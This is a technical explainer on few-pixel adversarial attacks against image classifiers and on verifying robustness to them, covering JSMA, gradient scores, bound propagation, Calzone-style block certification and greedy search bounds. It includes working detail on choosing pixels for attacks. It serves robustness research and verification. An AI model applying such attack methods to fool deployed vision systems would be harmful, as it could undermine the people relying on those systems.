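# Checking robustness to few-pixel attacks with pixel scores, greedy search and sampled pixel subsets

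## What must be shown, and what each kind of result proves

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image, computes a score for each of several classes, and answers with the highest-scoring class. A few-pixel attack changes that answer by altering a handful of pixels. The attacker can set those pixels to any value the image format permits, so a grey pixel can turn black or white, and the only limit is on how many pixels change. Attack programs search for a change that alters the classifier's answer, while verifiers try to prove mathematically that no such change exists.

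Neither side can try every choice of pixels, because there are far too many. People instead give each pixel an importance score that predicts how much changing it would hurt the classifier, or change the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the answer flips, or prove safety for a random sample of pixel sets and leave the rest unchecked. These shortcuts take little computation and are often informative, but people can easily overstate what they establish. To see how much the shortcuts leave out, we need the exact statement that a full check would have to prove.

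### The few-pixel ball and the margin

The attacker's budget, t, is the largest number of pixels the attacker may change in an image. The few-pixel ball around an image is the set of all images that differ from it in at most t pixels. Its technical name is the L0 ball of radius t, because the L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels in which they differ. A classifier is locally robust at an image, for budget t, if it gives every image in the ball the same label it gives the original. Robustness at one handwritten seven does not imply robustness at another, so researchers repeat the check for each test image.

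The margin turns the question into one about a single number. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which presents a new few-pixel attack, the attack succeeds exactly when the margin falls below zero. Everything then depends on the lowest margin anywhere in the ball. An attacker needs one image where it is negative. A verifier has to show that it stays positive everywhere, and a tie is not good enough: Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, who built a verifier for few-pixel attacks, demand a lowest margin strictly above zero. (They measure from the class the network predicts on the original image rather than from the true label. On a correctly classified image the two coincide.)

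A pixel in a colour image holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and an attacker allowed to change one pixel can change all three. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* that, with d channels, an attacker allowed to change t pixels can change t·d values. Some software counts the numbers instead of the pixels. The attack program σ-zero counts each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour image separately, although the image has only 1,024 pixels, so Deng and colleagues did not use it on their colour network.

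One can translate results between the two conventions, but the direction matters. A change to at most t numbers touches at most t pixels, so an attack that changes at most t numbers is also a valid attack on t pixels. A robustness proof gives a weaker guarantee when translated from numbers to pixels. Robustness to any three changed numbers guarantees robustness to only one fully repainted pixel, because each pixel has three numbers. From here on, t counts pixels.

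### How many sets there are

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains greyscale images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. To prove robustness for budget t, it is enough to verify every set of exactly t pixels, because a pixel that can take any value can also keep its original one. The number of such sets is the binomial coefficient C(784, t). The last column below assumes a hypothetical verifier that checks a thousand sets per second.

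| Budget t | Sets of t pixels | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10^7 | 22 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 6 months |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 77 years |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 10,000 years |

Each extra pixel multiplies the work by roughly a hundred. In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) consider the one-by-one approach infeasible for any budget above two pixels.

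This count covers only the choice of pixels. If each pixel can take 256 shades, a single set of four has about 4.3 billion combinations of values. These are also too many to test one by one, so a verifier needs a method that covers them all at once.

### A classifier with four pixels

It helps to have an example in which nothing is out of reach. Consider an image with four pixels a, b, c and d, each equal to 0 in the original and free to rise to 1, and a budget of t = 2. The network's margin is

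M − 2.5a − b − 4·max(0, c + d − 1),

where M is a constant, the margin of the unaltered image. Raising a to 1 lowers the margin by 2.5, and raising b lowers it by 1. Pixels c and d behave differently. The term max(0, c + d − 1) stays at zero until the two together exceed 1, so raising either of them alone does nothing at all, and raising both to 1 lowers the margin by 4.

There are six pairs of pixels. In every pair the margin is at its lowest when both pixels equal 1, which makes the full check a matter of six subtractions:

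| Pair | Lowest margin | At M = 3.75 | At M = 4.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | M − 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| {a, c} | M − 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| {a, d} | M − 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| {b, c} | M − 1 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| {b, d} | M − 1 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| {c, d} | M − 4 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At M = 3.75 the network is not robust, because {c, d} is vulnerable (a set of t pixels is vulnerable if some choice of their values changes the classifier's answer). It is the only vulnerable subset. At M = 4.25 all six pairs are safe, and {c, d} has the smallest remaining margin, 0.25.

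### Soundness, completeness and four results

A method is sound if it never reports "robust" when an attack within the budget exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the classifier is robust. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives formal definitions, in which a sound verifier produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete one produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. An incomplete verifier is sound but may answer "unknown" for a robust classifier.

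A sound but incomplete verifier can fail to certify an image that is robust, but it never certifies one that is not. In one experiment, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen took an MNIST network that classified 97 of 100 test images correctly. A complete verifier had established that 94 of those 97 images were robust to a change of any one pixel. They then ran a fast incomplete verifier on the same one-pixel balls, and it certified none of them. It reported nothing false, but anyone who read "unknown" as "vulnerable" would have been wrong about 94 of the 97 images. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes such cases as false alarms, which a sound method may produce, though it may not miss violations.

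A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every case only if it has enough time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that under a time limit it resolves only some cases and so behaves like an incomplete verifier. Deng and colleagues allowed half an hour per image on most of their networks. One small MNIST network classified all 100 of their test images correctly, and they already knew attacks on 43 of them at t = 5. Their verifier proved 52 of the other 57 robust, so the true number of robust images is between 52 and 57. Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

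With these terms in hand, here are the four results that a practitioner can come away with for a given image and budget.

| Result | What it proves | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The search found an attack | The classifier is not robust for budget t, or for any larger budget | Whether fewer pixels would do |
| The search found no attack | Nothing about robustness | Whether an attack exists |
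| The verifier certified some subsets | No attack exists that changes only pixels within one of those subsets | All the other subsets |
| The verifier certified every subset | The classifier is robust for budget t, and for any smaller budget | Larger budgets |

A successful attack is the easiest result to trust, because anyone can check it by counting the changed pixels, confirming that their values lie in the permitted range, and running the classifier once. The check doesn't depend on how the search found the image, so even an importance score with no justification can lead to a valid attack.

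A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, because a different attack may succeed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for two networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after training meant to harden them against few-pixel attacks. An attack that follows the network's gradient (the rates at which the margin responds to small changes in each pixel) failed on 75 to 84% of the images, while a random search that ignores the gradient failed on only 35 to 61%. Many of the images that survived the gradient attack were therefore vulnerable. The gradient attack did better on one network for larger photographs, where, with 50 pixels to change, it failed on 30.5% of images and the random search failed on 40.3%. Failure by several strong and dissimilar attacks gives some reason to suspect that a classifier is robust, but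 doesn't prove it.

The third result causes the most trouble because it contains real proofs, but only for some of the pixel sets. In the four-pixel network at M = 3.75, someone could correctly certify {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The classifier is still not robust, because the sixth pair, {c, d}, is vulnerable. On an MNIST image, the certified fraction is much smaller. A million certified sets of four pixels are about 0.006% of the 1.6 × 10^10 possible sets, and robustness requires that none of those sets be vulnerable. If the million sets are a random sample, they support a statistical estimate of how common vulnerable sets are, but they don't prove robustness.

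Incomplete verifiers and checks of selected subsets should not be grouped together as "partial verification", because they prove different things. When an incomplete verifier reports "robust" for the few-pixel ball, its argument covers every image in the ball. Its limitation is that it returns "unknown" in other cases. A check of selected subsets leaves some images out and proves nothing about them, however rigorously it examines the rest. The same program may be used for both, and the difference is whether the sets of images it is given together cover the whole ball.

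### Certifying one block

The whole ball can't usefully be submitted in one piece, because fast verifiers typically work on boxes, which are sets of images where each pixel ranges over its own interval independently of the others. A few-pixel ball is not a box, and since every pixel can change in some member of the ball, the smallest box that contains it lets all pixels change at once and is the space of all possible images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observe that no classifier will pass verification on that box, since it would have to give every image the same answer.

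The practical unit to verify is a block, a set of k pixels that may all vary at once, with k between t and the number of pixels in the image. The allowed inputs form a box in which each pixel in the block ranges over [0, 1] and every other pixel keeps its original value. A block is certified once a sound verifier has proved that no values of its pixels change the answer.

The usual way to obtain the proof is linear bound propagation. The neural networks considered here alternate between weighted sums, which are linear and easy to minimise over a box, and a nonlinear function called the ReLU, which turns an input z into max(0, z). The ReLU's graph has a kink at zero, so linear bound propagation replaces the function with straight lines that are guaranteed to bound it from above and below over the range of values z can take. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*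 (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

1. Write down the interval for each pixel.
2. Work forward through the network and find, for each ReLU, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input z.
3. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. If u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases it is already linear over the box and needs no approximation.
4. If l is below 0 and u above it, enclose the ReLU between two lines. The upper one runs straight from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), and its formula is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower one is αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1.
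5. Start from the margin and substitute backwards, layer by layer. Wherever a ReLU's output enters with a negative weight, use the upper line; wherever it enters with a positive weight, use the lower one. What remains at the end is a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the box.
6. Minimise that function by setting each pixel with a positive coefficient to its smallest value and each pixel with a negative coefficient to its largest. If the minimum is above zero, the block is certified. If it isn't, the answer is "unknown".

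With more than two classes, the verifier bounds the correct class's lead over each rival separately and takes the smallest bound. Any slope α in the range gives a sound bound, but some values give tighter bounds than others. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines, while the later α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by numerical optimisation.

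In the block {c, d} of the four-pixel network at M = 4.25, pixels a and b stay at 0. The ReLU's input, z = c + d − 1, ranges from −1 to 1, so step 4 applies and the upper line is (z + 1)/2, or (c + d)/2. The ReLU has weight −4 in the margin, so the margin's lower bound uses the upper line and does not depend on α. That bound is 4.25 − 2c − 2d, whose minimum over the block is 0.25, so the block is certified. At M = 3.75 the same calculation gives −0.25, so the answer is "unknown", and in this case an attack does exist.

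The bound is exact here only because the line touches the ReLU at its two ends. Between them, the line is pessimistic. At c = 1 and d = 0, for example, it deducts 2 from the margin although the network's actual margin does not drop. Over many neurons and layers, such errors can add up until the method fails to prove that a robust block is robust.

The method is sound because each step relies only on inequalities already established. Deng and colleagues prove this by induction. The first weighted sums involve no ReLU, so their limits are exact. If the limits are right up to some layer, the lines drawn from them enclose the ReLUs, so the limits for the next layer are also right. The final linear function therefore lies below the margin for every image in the box, including untested ones.

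LeCates and Wu state that their program's guarantees, like those of other leading verifiers, hold only up to floating-point rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that differences between a full-precision network and the same network as deployed can mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, which *SoundnessBench* (2024) is designed to expose. Strictly, a certificate is a proof about the network as a mathematical object, and it relies on the assumption that the software that produced it is correct.

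Certifying a block of more than t pixels proves far more than certifying a single set of t pixels, because it covers every set of t pixels inside the block. An image that changes only t of the block's pixels leaves the others at their original values, which the block's intervals permit, so the image lies in the box and the proof applies to it. The verifier Calzone, which Shapira and colleagues describe and improve on, uses blocks of up to 99 pixels. Certifying one block of that size covers all C(99, 4) four-pixel sets inside it, about 3.8 million, in a single run.

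In the four-pixel network, too, one certificate can settle several pairs of pixels. For the block {a, b, c} at M = 3.75, d is fixed at 0 and the ReLU's input never exceeds 0, so the margin is exactly 3.75 − 2.5a − b, and its minimum is 0.25. This certificate settles {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. To prove robustness outright, one needs a certificate for every block in a covering, which is a collection of blocks such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them.

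A block can fail even when every subset within the pixel budget is safe. At M = 4.25, the block {a, c, d} fails because setting all three pixels to 1 gives a margin of −2.25. A complete verifier would also find that the block is not robust, so the straight lines are not to blame. But this image changes three pixels when the budget is two, and all three pairs inside the block are safe. Calzone therefore splits a failed block into smaller ones. It uses a complete method, mixed-integer linear programming, only when a block has shrunk to exactly t pixels, because any counterexample at that size is an attack within the budget. This method represents each ReLU exactly by treating its on or off state as a yes-or-no variable.

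## Scoring pixels by their influence

When only some sets of t pixels can be checked, it is best to start with those most likely to allow an attack, and importance scores are a guess at which sets those are. Most scoring methods rate single pixels, so an MNIST image needs only 784 scores, whatever the value of t.

The guess works when dangerous sets consist of pixels that are dangerous individually. This is not always the case, and the commonly used scores also measure the danger of single pixels inaccurately, each in a different way.

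### The saliency map

The practice goes back to Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Their attacker first picks a target class, the wrong answer that the network should give, and then computes two slopes for each pixel. A is the rate at which the target's output rises as the pixel gets brighter. B is the sum of the same rates over all the other classes. The pixel's score is

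A·|B| if A is positive and B is negative, and 0 otherwise.

A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the network's output for the target class, lowers its outputs for the other classes, or both. A second map, with the signs reversed, ranks pixels for darkening. The slopes for every class and pixel form the network's Jacobian matrix, so the method is called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

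Very few pixels meet both conditions alone. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) calls the single-pixel conditions overly strict, and Papernot and colleagues had already moved to pairs for that reason. They add the two pixels' A values, add their B values, and then apply the conditions to the sums. In their example, one pixel has A = 5 and B = 0.1, and another has A = −0.5 and B = −6. Each fails alone, but together they have A = 4.5 and B = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6. The name "pair score" is slightly misleading, because the calculation adds the pixels' separate slopes and never runs the network with both pixels changed.

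The slopes take little computation, because one gradient for the target's output and one for the sum of the others cover the whole image. Most of the computation comes from the pairs of pixels, of which a 224 × 224 photograph has about 1.26 billion. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists the amount of computation needed for large images as an important limitation of JSMA.

The score also ignores how much a pixel's brightness can still change. A pixel at brightness 0.95 with a slope of 5 can add at most 0.25 to the target's output, if the slope holds, while a black pixel with a slope of 1 can add 1. Each map covers only one target class, so checking for every possible wrong answer on MNIST takes nine maps. B also gives every other class the same weight, even classes the network assigns almost no probability. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) corrects for this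 by shrinking the slopes of improbable classes.

### The gradient multiplied by the room to move

A simpler score starts from the margin. Let g be the slope of the margin with respect to one channel of a pixel, and let x be the channel's present value, between 0 and 1. If g is negative, brightening the channel lowers the margin, and there is room to brighten it by 1 − x. If g is positive, darkening helps the attacker, and the room is x. The score of the pixel is the sum, over its channels, of

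max(−g(1 − x), g·x).

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses this quantity as its "add score", the predicted drop in the margin when the attacker adds the pixel to the set of changed ones. For example, suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the margin's slopes in those channels are −3, −3 and 2. Red can rise by 0.8, so it contributes 2.4. Green has the same slope but can rise by only 0.1, so it contributes 0.3. Blue can fall by 0.5, so it contributes 1. The score is the sum, 3.7, and the same calculation gives the colour to try, with red and green at 1 and blue at 0.

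Scoring all the pixels together takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and one backward pass (the calculation of the gradient). A backward pass is usually counted as two forward passes, so the full ranking takes the equivalent of three. The method needs no target class because the margin already compares the correct class with its strongest rival. However, the margin includes only the rival that is currently strongest. If a handwritten 5 has 3 as its runner-up, the gradient contains no information about class 8, even if a large change could raise its score above both.

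A common related score, "gradient times input", is a bad choice for few-pixel attacks. It multiplies the slope by x, which predicts the effect of turning the pixel black. A pixel that is already black therefore scores zero, however steep the slope. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and the attacker may turn any of it white.

A pixel that the attacker has already changed has a matching "drop score", the sum of −g·v over its channels, where v is the change in each channel. The score predicts how much of the margin would come back if the attacker restored the pixel, and it uses the gradient already computed.

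### Measuring the change

One can also measure a pixel's influence by changing the pixel and running the network, rather than predicting the effect. The pixel's measured score is the original margin minus the lowest margin that any tested value produces. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines a similar score for any set of t pixels, using the network's confidence in its original answer instead of the margin. Its method searches for the lowest confidence on a grid of pixel values. Even at t = 1, a batch of 20 MNIST images requires 15,680 separate searches. The method processes the grid points together on a graphics processor, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of images to classify.

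Confidence in the correct class is a weaker score than the margin between that class and its strongest rival. Suppose that changing one set of pixels lowers the correct class to 40% and leaves two rivals at 30% each, while changing another set lowers it only to 45% but raises one rival to 50%. The first set causes the larger drop in confidence, but only the second changes the predicted label. Ruan and colleagues test for a changed label only at the set with the largest drop, so their procedure could miss a case like this. Scoring by margin would rank the second set first.

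The table below compares the number of forward passes each method needs. The counts for the measured scores are based on trying only the extreme values, 0 and 1, in each channel. This is a further approximation, since some attacks may need a value in between.

| Score | MNIST image, 28 × 28, greyscale | Photograph, 224 × 224, colour |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times room, all pixels | 3 | 3 |
| JSMA slopes, one target | 5, plus 306,936 pair comparisons | 5, plus 1.26 billion pair comparisons |
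| Measured change, single pixels | 1,568 | 401,408 |
| Measured change, pairs | 1.2 million | 8.1 × 10^10 |

When t = 1, measuring every pixel at every permitted value is the full check. For larger t, single-pixel measurements show only the effect of changing each pixel while the others stay fixed.

### Scores for the four-pixel network

In the four-pixel network, the margin is M − 2.5a − b − 4·max(0, c + d − 1), and all four pixels start at 0. At this starting point, the margin's slopes with respect to a, b, c and d are −2.5, −1, 0 and 0. Each pixel can increase by 1, so the gradient scores are 2.5, 1, 0 and 0.

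| Pair | Sum of gradient scores | Measured drop for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| {a, c} or {a, d} | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| {b, c} or {b, d} | 1 | 1 |
| {c, d} | 0 | 4 |

At M = 3.75, the only vulnerable pair is the one at the bottom of the ranking. Someone who followed the scores would change a and b and fail, because the margin would still be 0.25.

The gradient scores are correct for each pixel on its own, since the measured single-pixel scores are also 2.5, 1, 0 and 0. JSMA's pairing also misses the drop of 4 from changing c and d together, because it adds two slopes of zero. Finding that drop requires measuring the effect of changing both pixels at once, which on a real image means testing hundreds of thousands of pairs or more.

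The term max(0, c + d − 1) behaves like a logical AND, since it is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either is 0. Papernot and colleagues introduced their method on a tiny network that they had trained to compute AND. The network's slopes are small when either input is close to 0, and they concluded that such inputs are harder to manipulate. That is reasonable for the small changes in their example, but a few-pixel attacker with t = 2 can move both inputs from 0 to 1. This changes the output from 0 to 1, even though the slopes at the starting point are tiny.

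Such pairs seem to be uncommon in real networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the effect of swapping one changed pixel for a new one with the sum of the two separate effects, and the correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on all 17 networks. Pixel effects therefore mostly add up, but the test covered only a sample of swaps, and one exceptional pair among hundreds of thousands would hardly change the correlation. In the four-pixel network, too, the effects add up exactly in five of the six pairs.

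### Why a gradient misjudges a full pixel change

The gradient can be a very poor estimate of even a single pixel's effect, because it is the slope of the margin at the pixel's current value, while a few-pixel attacker may move the pixel across its whole range. For example, if brightening a black pixel through the first tenth of its range steadily lowers the margin by 0.5 and brightening it further has no effect, the initial slope is −5. The pixel's score is then 5, ten times its true effect. A pixel that has no effect until it is half bright scores zero, however much it lowers the margin after that.

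*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that the true change in the margin differs from the predicted one by at most λC/2. Here C is the number of channels, and λ is the curvature constant, meaning that if the pixel moves a distance s, its gradient changes by at most λs.

1. No channel can change by more than 1, so if v is the list of changes in the C channels, its squared length |v|² is at most C.
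2. When the pixel has covered a fraction s of the way, it has moved a distance s|v|, and its gradient differs from the starting gradient by at most λs|v|.
3. At that point the prediction is drifting away from the truth at a rate of at most λs|v|².
4. Summing this drift from s = 0 to s = 1 gives at most λ|v|²/2, which is at most λC/2.

If λ is 2 for a colour pixel, the prediction can be off by as much as 3. Only a score above 3 would then guarantee that the change lowers the margin, and the order of two such pixels would be certain only if their scores differed by more than 6. In attacks that limit each pixel to a tiny change, the error is tiny because |v|² is. Few-pixel attacks have no such limit, so the size of the error depends on the curvature.

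The bound helps explain the problem but does less to solve it. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so no finite λ holds across such a point, and the paper doesn't try to estimate λ for real networks. The bound also covers only one pixel at a time. In the four-pixel network, changing c alone never switches the ReLU on, so λ is 0 and the prediction is exact, but the pair {c, d} is still vulnerable.

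### How well the scores predict real changes

Without a usable λ, one has to compare predictions with actual changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* did this on 12 networks for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It used a search that keeps t pixels changed and repeatedly tries swapping some of them for others. It stopped the search before the 100th and 1,000th steps, on 64 images per network that were still classified correctly. At each stop, it tried changing each unchanged pixel to the colour indicated by the gradient and restoring each changed pixel, and ran the network each time to get the true margin.

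The results before step 1,000 are below. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative value means the predictions tend to be higher where the actual values are lower. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the pixels.

| Networks | Adding a pixel: predicted against true change | Adding a pixel: rank correlation | Restoring a pixel: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
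| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks with few-pixel training | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Standard ImageNet network | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| Four robust ImageNet networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

("Robust" here means trained against small changes spread over the whole image.) These correlations are weak for a score used to choose pixels. Even the best value for adding a pixel, 0.28, means that the prediction accounts for about 8% of the variation in the true effect. The drop score is far better on ImageNet, so the gradient is useful there for deciding which changed pixel to drop. The drop score can't help choose the first pixel, because no pixel has changed yet.

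On two robust ImageNet networks, the scores were less reliable for the highest-ranked pixels than for the rest. The top 0.1% of unchanged pixels, about 50 of them, had an average predicted effect on the margin of −0.07 to −0.08, but the true effect was +0.02 to +0.05, so changing them raised the margin. The highest-scoring pixels had the steepest gradients, and the straight-line prediction was also least accurate for them. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top pixels did lower the margin, but by only a fifth or a sixth of the predicted amount.

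The gradient was a somewhat better guide to a new pixel's colour than to its location. A colour pixel has eight combinations of extreme values, so a random guess finds the best one 12.5% of the time. Choosing by the gradient found the best one in 26 to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and in 15 to 23% on ImageNet. On the two networks with few-pixel training, it did no better than chance.

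These figures come from a hard sample. After nearly 1,000 steps, the search has already broken the easiest images and made the most obvious improvements on the others, so the gradient is least likely to help with what remains. On the three robust convolutional ImageNet networks, swaps chosen with the gradient succeeded 1.2 to 2.2 times as often as random ones before step 100, but only 0.5 to 0.8 times as often before step 1,000. The table therefore doesn't measure how the scores perform on unaltered images.

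*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives evidence that the first gradient can also mislead. Zhong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against an attack that takes a single gradient step to choose and colour 20 pixels. The trained network correctly classified 90.4% of the images altered by that attack, compared with 77.5% of unaltered images. A much stronger combination of attacks, also changing 20 pixels, reduced its accuracy to 0%. They also tried scaling down the single-step changes, in case the pixels were right but the colours too extreme, and accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The strong attacks were changing very different pixels. This network is an extreme case, because its training rewarded it for making the single-step attack's choice of pixels ineffective. The two networks in the table with reversed rankings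 had also trained against a gradient-guided few-pixel attack, though one that took more steps.

### When to recompute the scores

A gradient score describes the image it was computed on, and changing a pixel produces a new image. Computing the scores only once takes the least computation. GreedyPixel, an attack from 2025, does this by ranking the pixels by their gradients on the unaltered image and keeping that order. JSMA computes a new saliency map after every pair of pixel changes. Its successful attacks on MNIST changed about 32 pixels on average, which required around 16 maps.

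*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* keeps its ranking until a change lowers the attacker's objective, and then takes the gradient at the new image. To have that gradient ready, it runs a forward and a backward pass at every attempt, so 10,000 steps take as much compute as 30,000 forward passes. Measuring the ranking takes more: a single ranking of a 224 × 224 photograph, with just one trial colour per pixel, requires 50,176 forward passes and is out of date once another pixel changes.

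Recomputing the scores after a pixel changes can reveal interactions that the first ranking missed. Suppose an attacker on the four-pixel network happens to start by setting d to 1. Raising c then lowers the margin by 4, which a new measurement would detect. A new gradient may still miss it, because the ReLU's input is now exactly 0, at its kink, where standard software takes the slope to be 0. Either way, the first ranking gave the attacker no reason to start with d.

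### Attribution maps as a guide to vulnerability

People also compute pixel scores to explain a network's answer. An attribution map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the answer, and the highest-scoring pixels might also be where the network is easiest to attack. Recent experiments have tested versions of this idea, but mostly by changing far more pixels than a few-pixel attacker can.

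*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) restricted an attack to the top 5% of pixels on each of six kinds of attribution map, using 100 ImageNet images. At a resolution of 224 × 224, that is about 2,500 pixels, and the attack could shift each by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range. Depending on the map, the attack succeeded on 85.2 to 98.8% of images for one network and 56.5 to 71.8% for another. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave the highest rate on both networks. The comparison had no random set of 2,500 pixels as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the success was due to the maps.

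The same paper distinguishes its own method from sensitivity maps. The method looks for the smallest set of pixels that is enough to preserve the answer. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, it may mark a single strawberry, whereas a sensitivity map marks them all. An attacker instead wants pixels that change the answer. With this method's pixels, the attack had its lowest success rate on one network and tied for its lowest on the other.

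*DDSA* (2026) also used an attribution map to choose which pixels to attack, and reports success rates above 98% when attacking 40% of the image's pixels. On a photograph that is thousands of pixels, so the result is weak evidence about budgets of five or twenty. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes a more relevant measure, though it is still based on the size of the change. It is the smallest change to a chosen set of pixels that makes the network misclassify the image. A few-pixel version would let the t top-ranked pixels take any values and compare the result with random sets of t pixels.

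*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) argues for scoring pixels with SHAP values, which divide the difference between the network's output and its average output among the pixels. The paper claims that they beat plain gradients because they reflect the size of a pixel's influence, so the attacker can change fewer pixels. This is a fair criticism of plain gradients, but SHAP values measure the influence of a pixel's current value, and the attacker cares about the values it could take. The paper finds that pixels of medium brightness tend to have SHAP values near zero, even though an attacker can still move such a pixel by half the range in either direction.

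Gradient-based maps are also unstable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a nearly invisible change to the image drastically changed the map but barely affected the network's output. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries. Two almost identical images can therefore have quite different maps, even though most few-pixel attacks on the first would probably work on the second.

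The GreedyPixel runs in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* are the closest thing to a direct test. In these runs, the attack could change only the 20 pixels with the highest gradients on the unaltered image. The nine robust CIFAR-10 networks still classified 48 to 69% of all test images correctly, compared with only 6 to 18% under a random search that could use any 20 pixels. GreedyPixel sets its pixels one at a time and may miss attacks within its own 20, so part of the gap could be due to the search. Even so, such a large gap suggests that on many images the vulnerable sets include pixels from outside the top 20.

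## Choosing pixels greedily and by local search

An importance score rates pixels one at a time, but an attack needs a set of t pixels. The simplest way to build this set is greedy search, which repeatedly adds the pixel with the best score and never removes a pixel once added.

### The greedy algorithm

1. Score every unchanged pixel on the current image, which at the start is the original.
2. Change the highest-scoring pixel to the value its score recommends, and run the network.
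3. If the margin is below zero, stop and report the attack.
4. If t pixels have changed, stop and report failure.
5. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the altered image.

Step 1 can use any pixel score. JSMA follows this pattern with gradient scores, choosing two pixels at a time. Measured scores take more computation, but the total is still small. On an MNIST image with t = 5, trying black and white for every remaining pixel in every round takes 7,820 forward passes, compared with 2.4 × 10^12 possible five-pixel sets.

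For the four-pixel network at M = 3.75, the measured scores for a, b, c and d are 2.5, 1, 0 and 0. Because these scores are measured, gradient error cannot affect the search. The search changes a, and the margin falls to 1.25. Rescoring gives 1 for b and still 0 for c and d, so the search changes b, and the margin falls to 0.25. The search has now reached its budget of two pixels and reports failure, although changing c and d would have brought the margin to −0.25.

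Rescoring didn't help, because c only becomes valuable after d has changed.

### When greedy choice carries a guarantee

For some problems, greedy choice is provably close to the best choice. To state when this holds, let F(S) be the largest drop in the margin that an attacker can cause by changing only pixels in the set S. The classifier is robust for budget t exactly when F(S) is smaller than the original margin M for every set S of t pixels. Adding pixels to S never makes F(S) smaller, since the attacker can leave the extra pixels unchanged.

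F is submodular if it has diminishing returns: whenever A is contained in B and pixel i is in neither,

F(A with i) − F(A) ≥ F(B with i) − F(B).

In words, adding a pixel to a small set increases F at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Suppose F has this property, and let O be the t-pixel set with the largest drop. The greedy guarantee then follows in a few lines.

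1. After i picks, the greedy set is S_i. Adding all of O to it gives a drop of at least F(O).
2. Add the pixels of O one at a time. By diminishing returns, each contributes no more than it would have contributed to S_i directly.
3. The greedy search picks the pixel with the largest contribution, so none of these t contributions exceeds the gain from its next pick.
4. The gap F(O) − F(S_i) is therefore at most t times the next gain, which means that each pick closes at least a fraction 1/t of the gap.
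5. After t picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/t)^t times F(O), which is always less than F(O)/e, or about 37% of it.

Greedy search thus achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible drop. The guaranteed share is higher for small budgets, at 75% for t = 2 and 67% for t = 5.

A failed attack would then be far more informative, because it would give a bound on all the subsets even though the search looked at only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose F is submodular, the original margin is 10, and greedy search with t = 20 lowers it by 6. The guaranteed share for 20 pixels is 64.15%, so no set of 20 pixels can lower the margin by more than 6/0.6415, or about 9.35. The margin therefore stays above 0.6 everywhere in the few-pixel ball, and the classifier is robust there.

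Step 2 also gives a bound that is often tighter. For any set S, the largest drop is at most F(S) plus the sum of the t largest contributions that single pixels would make to S. The greedy search has already measured these contributions for every set it passed through.

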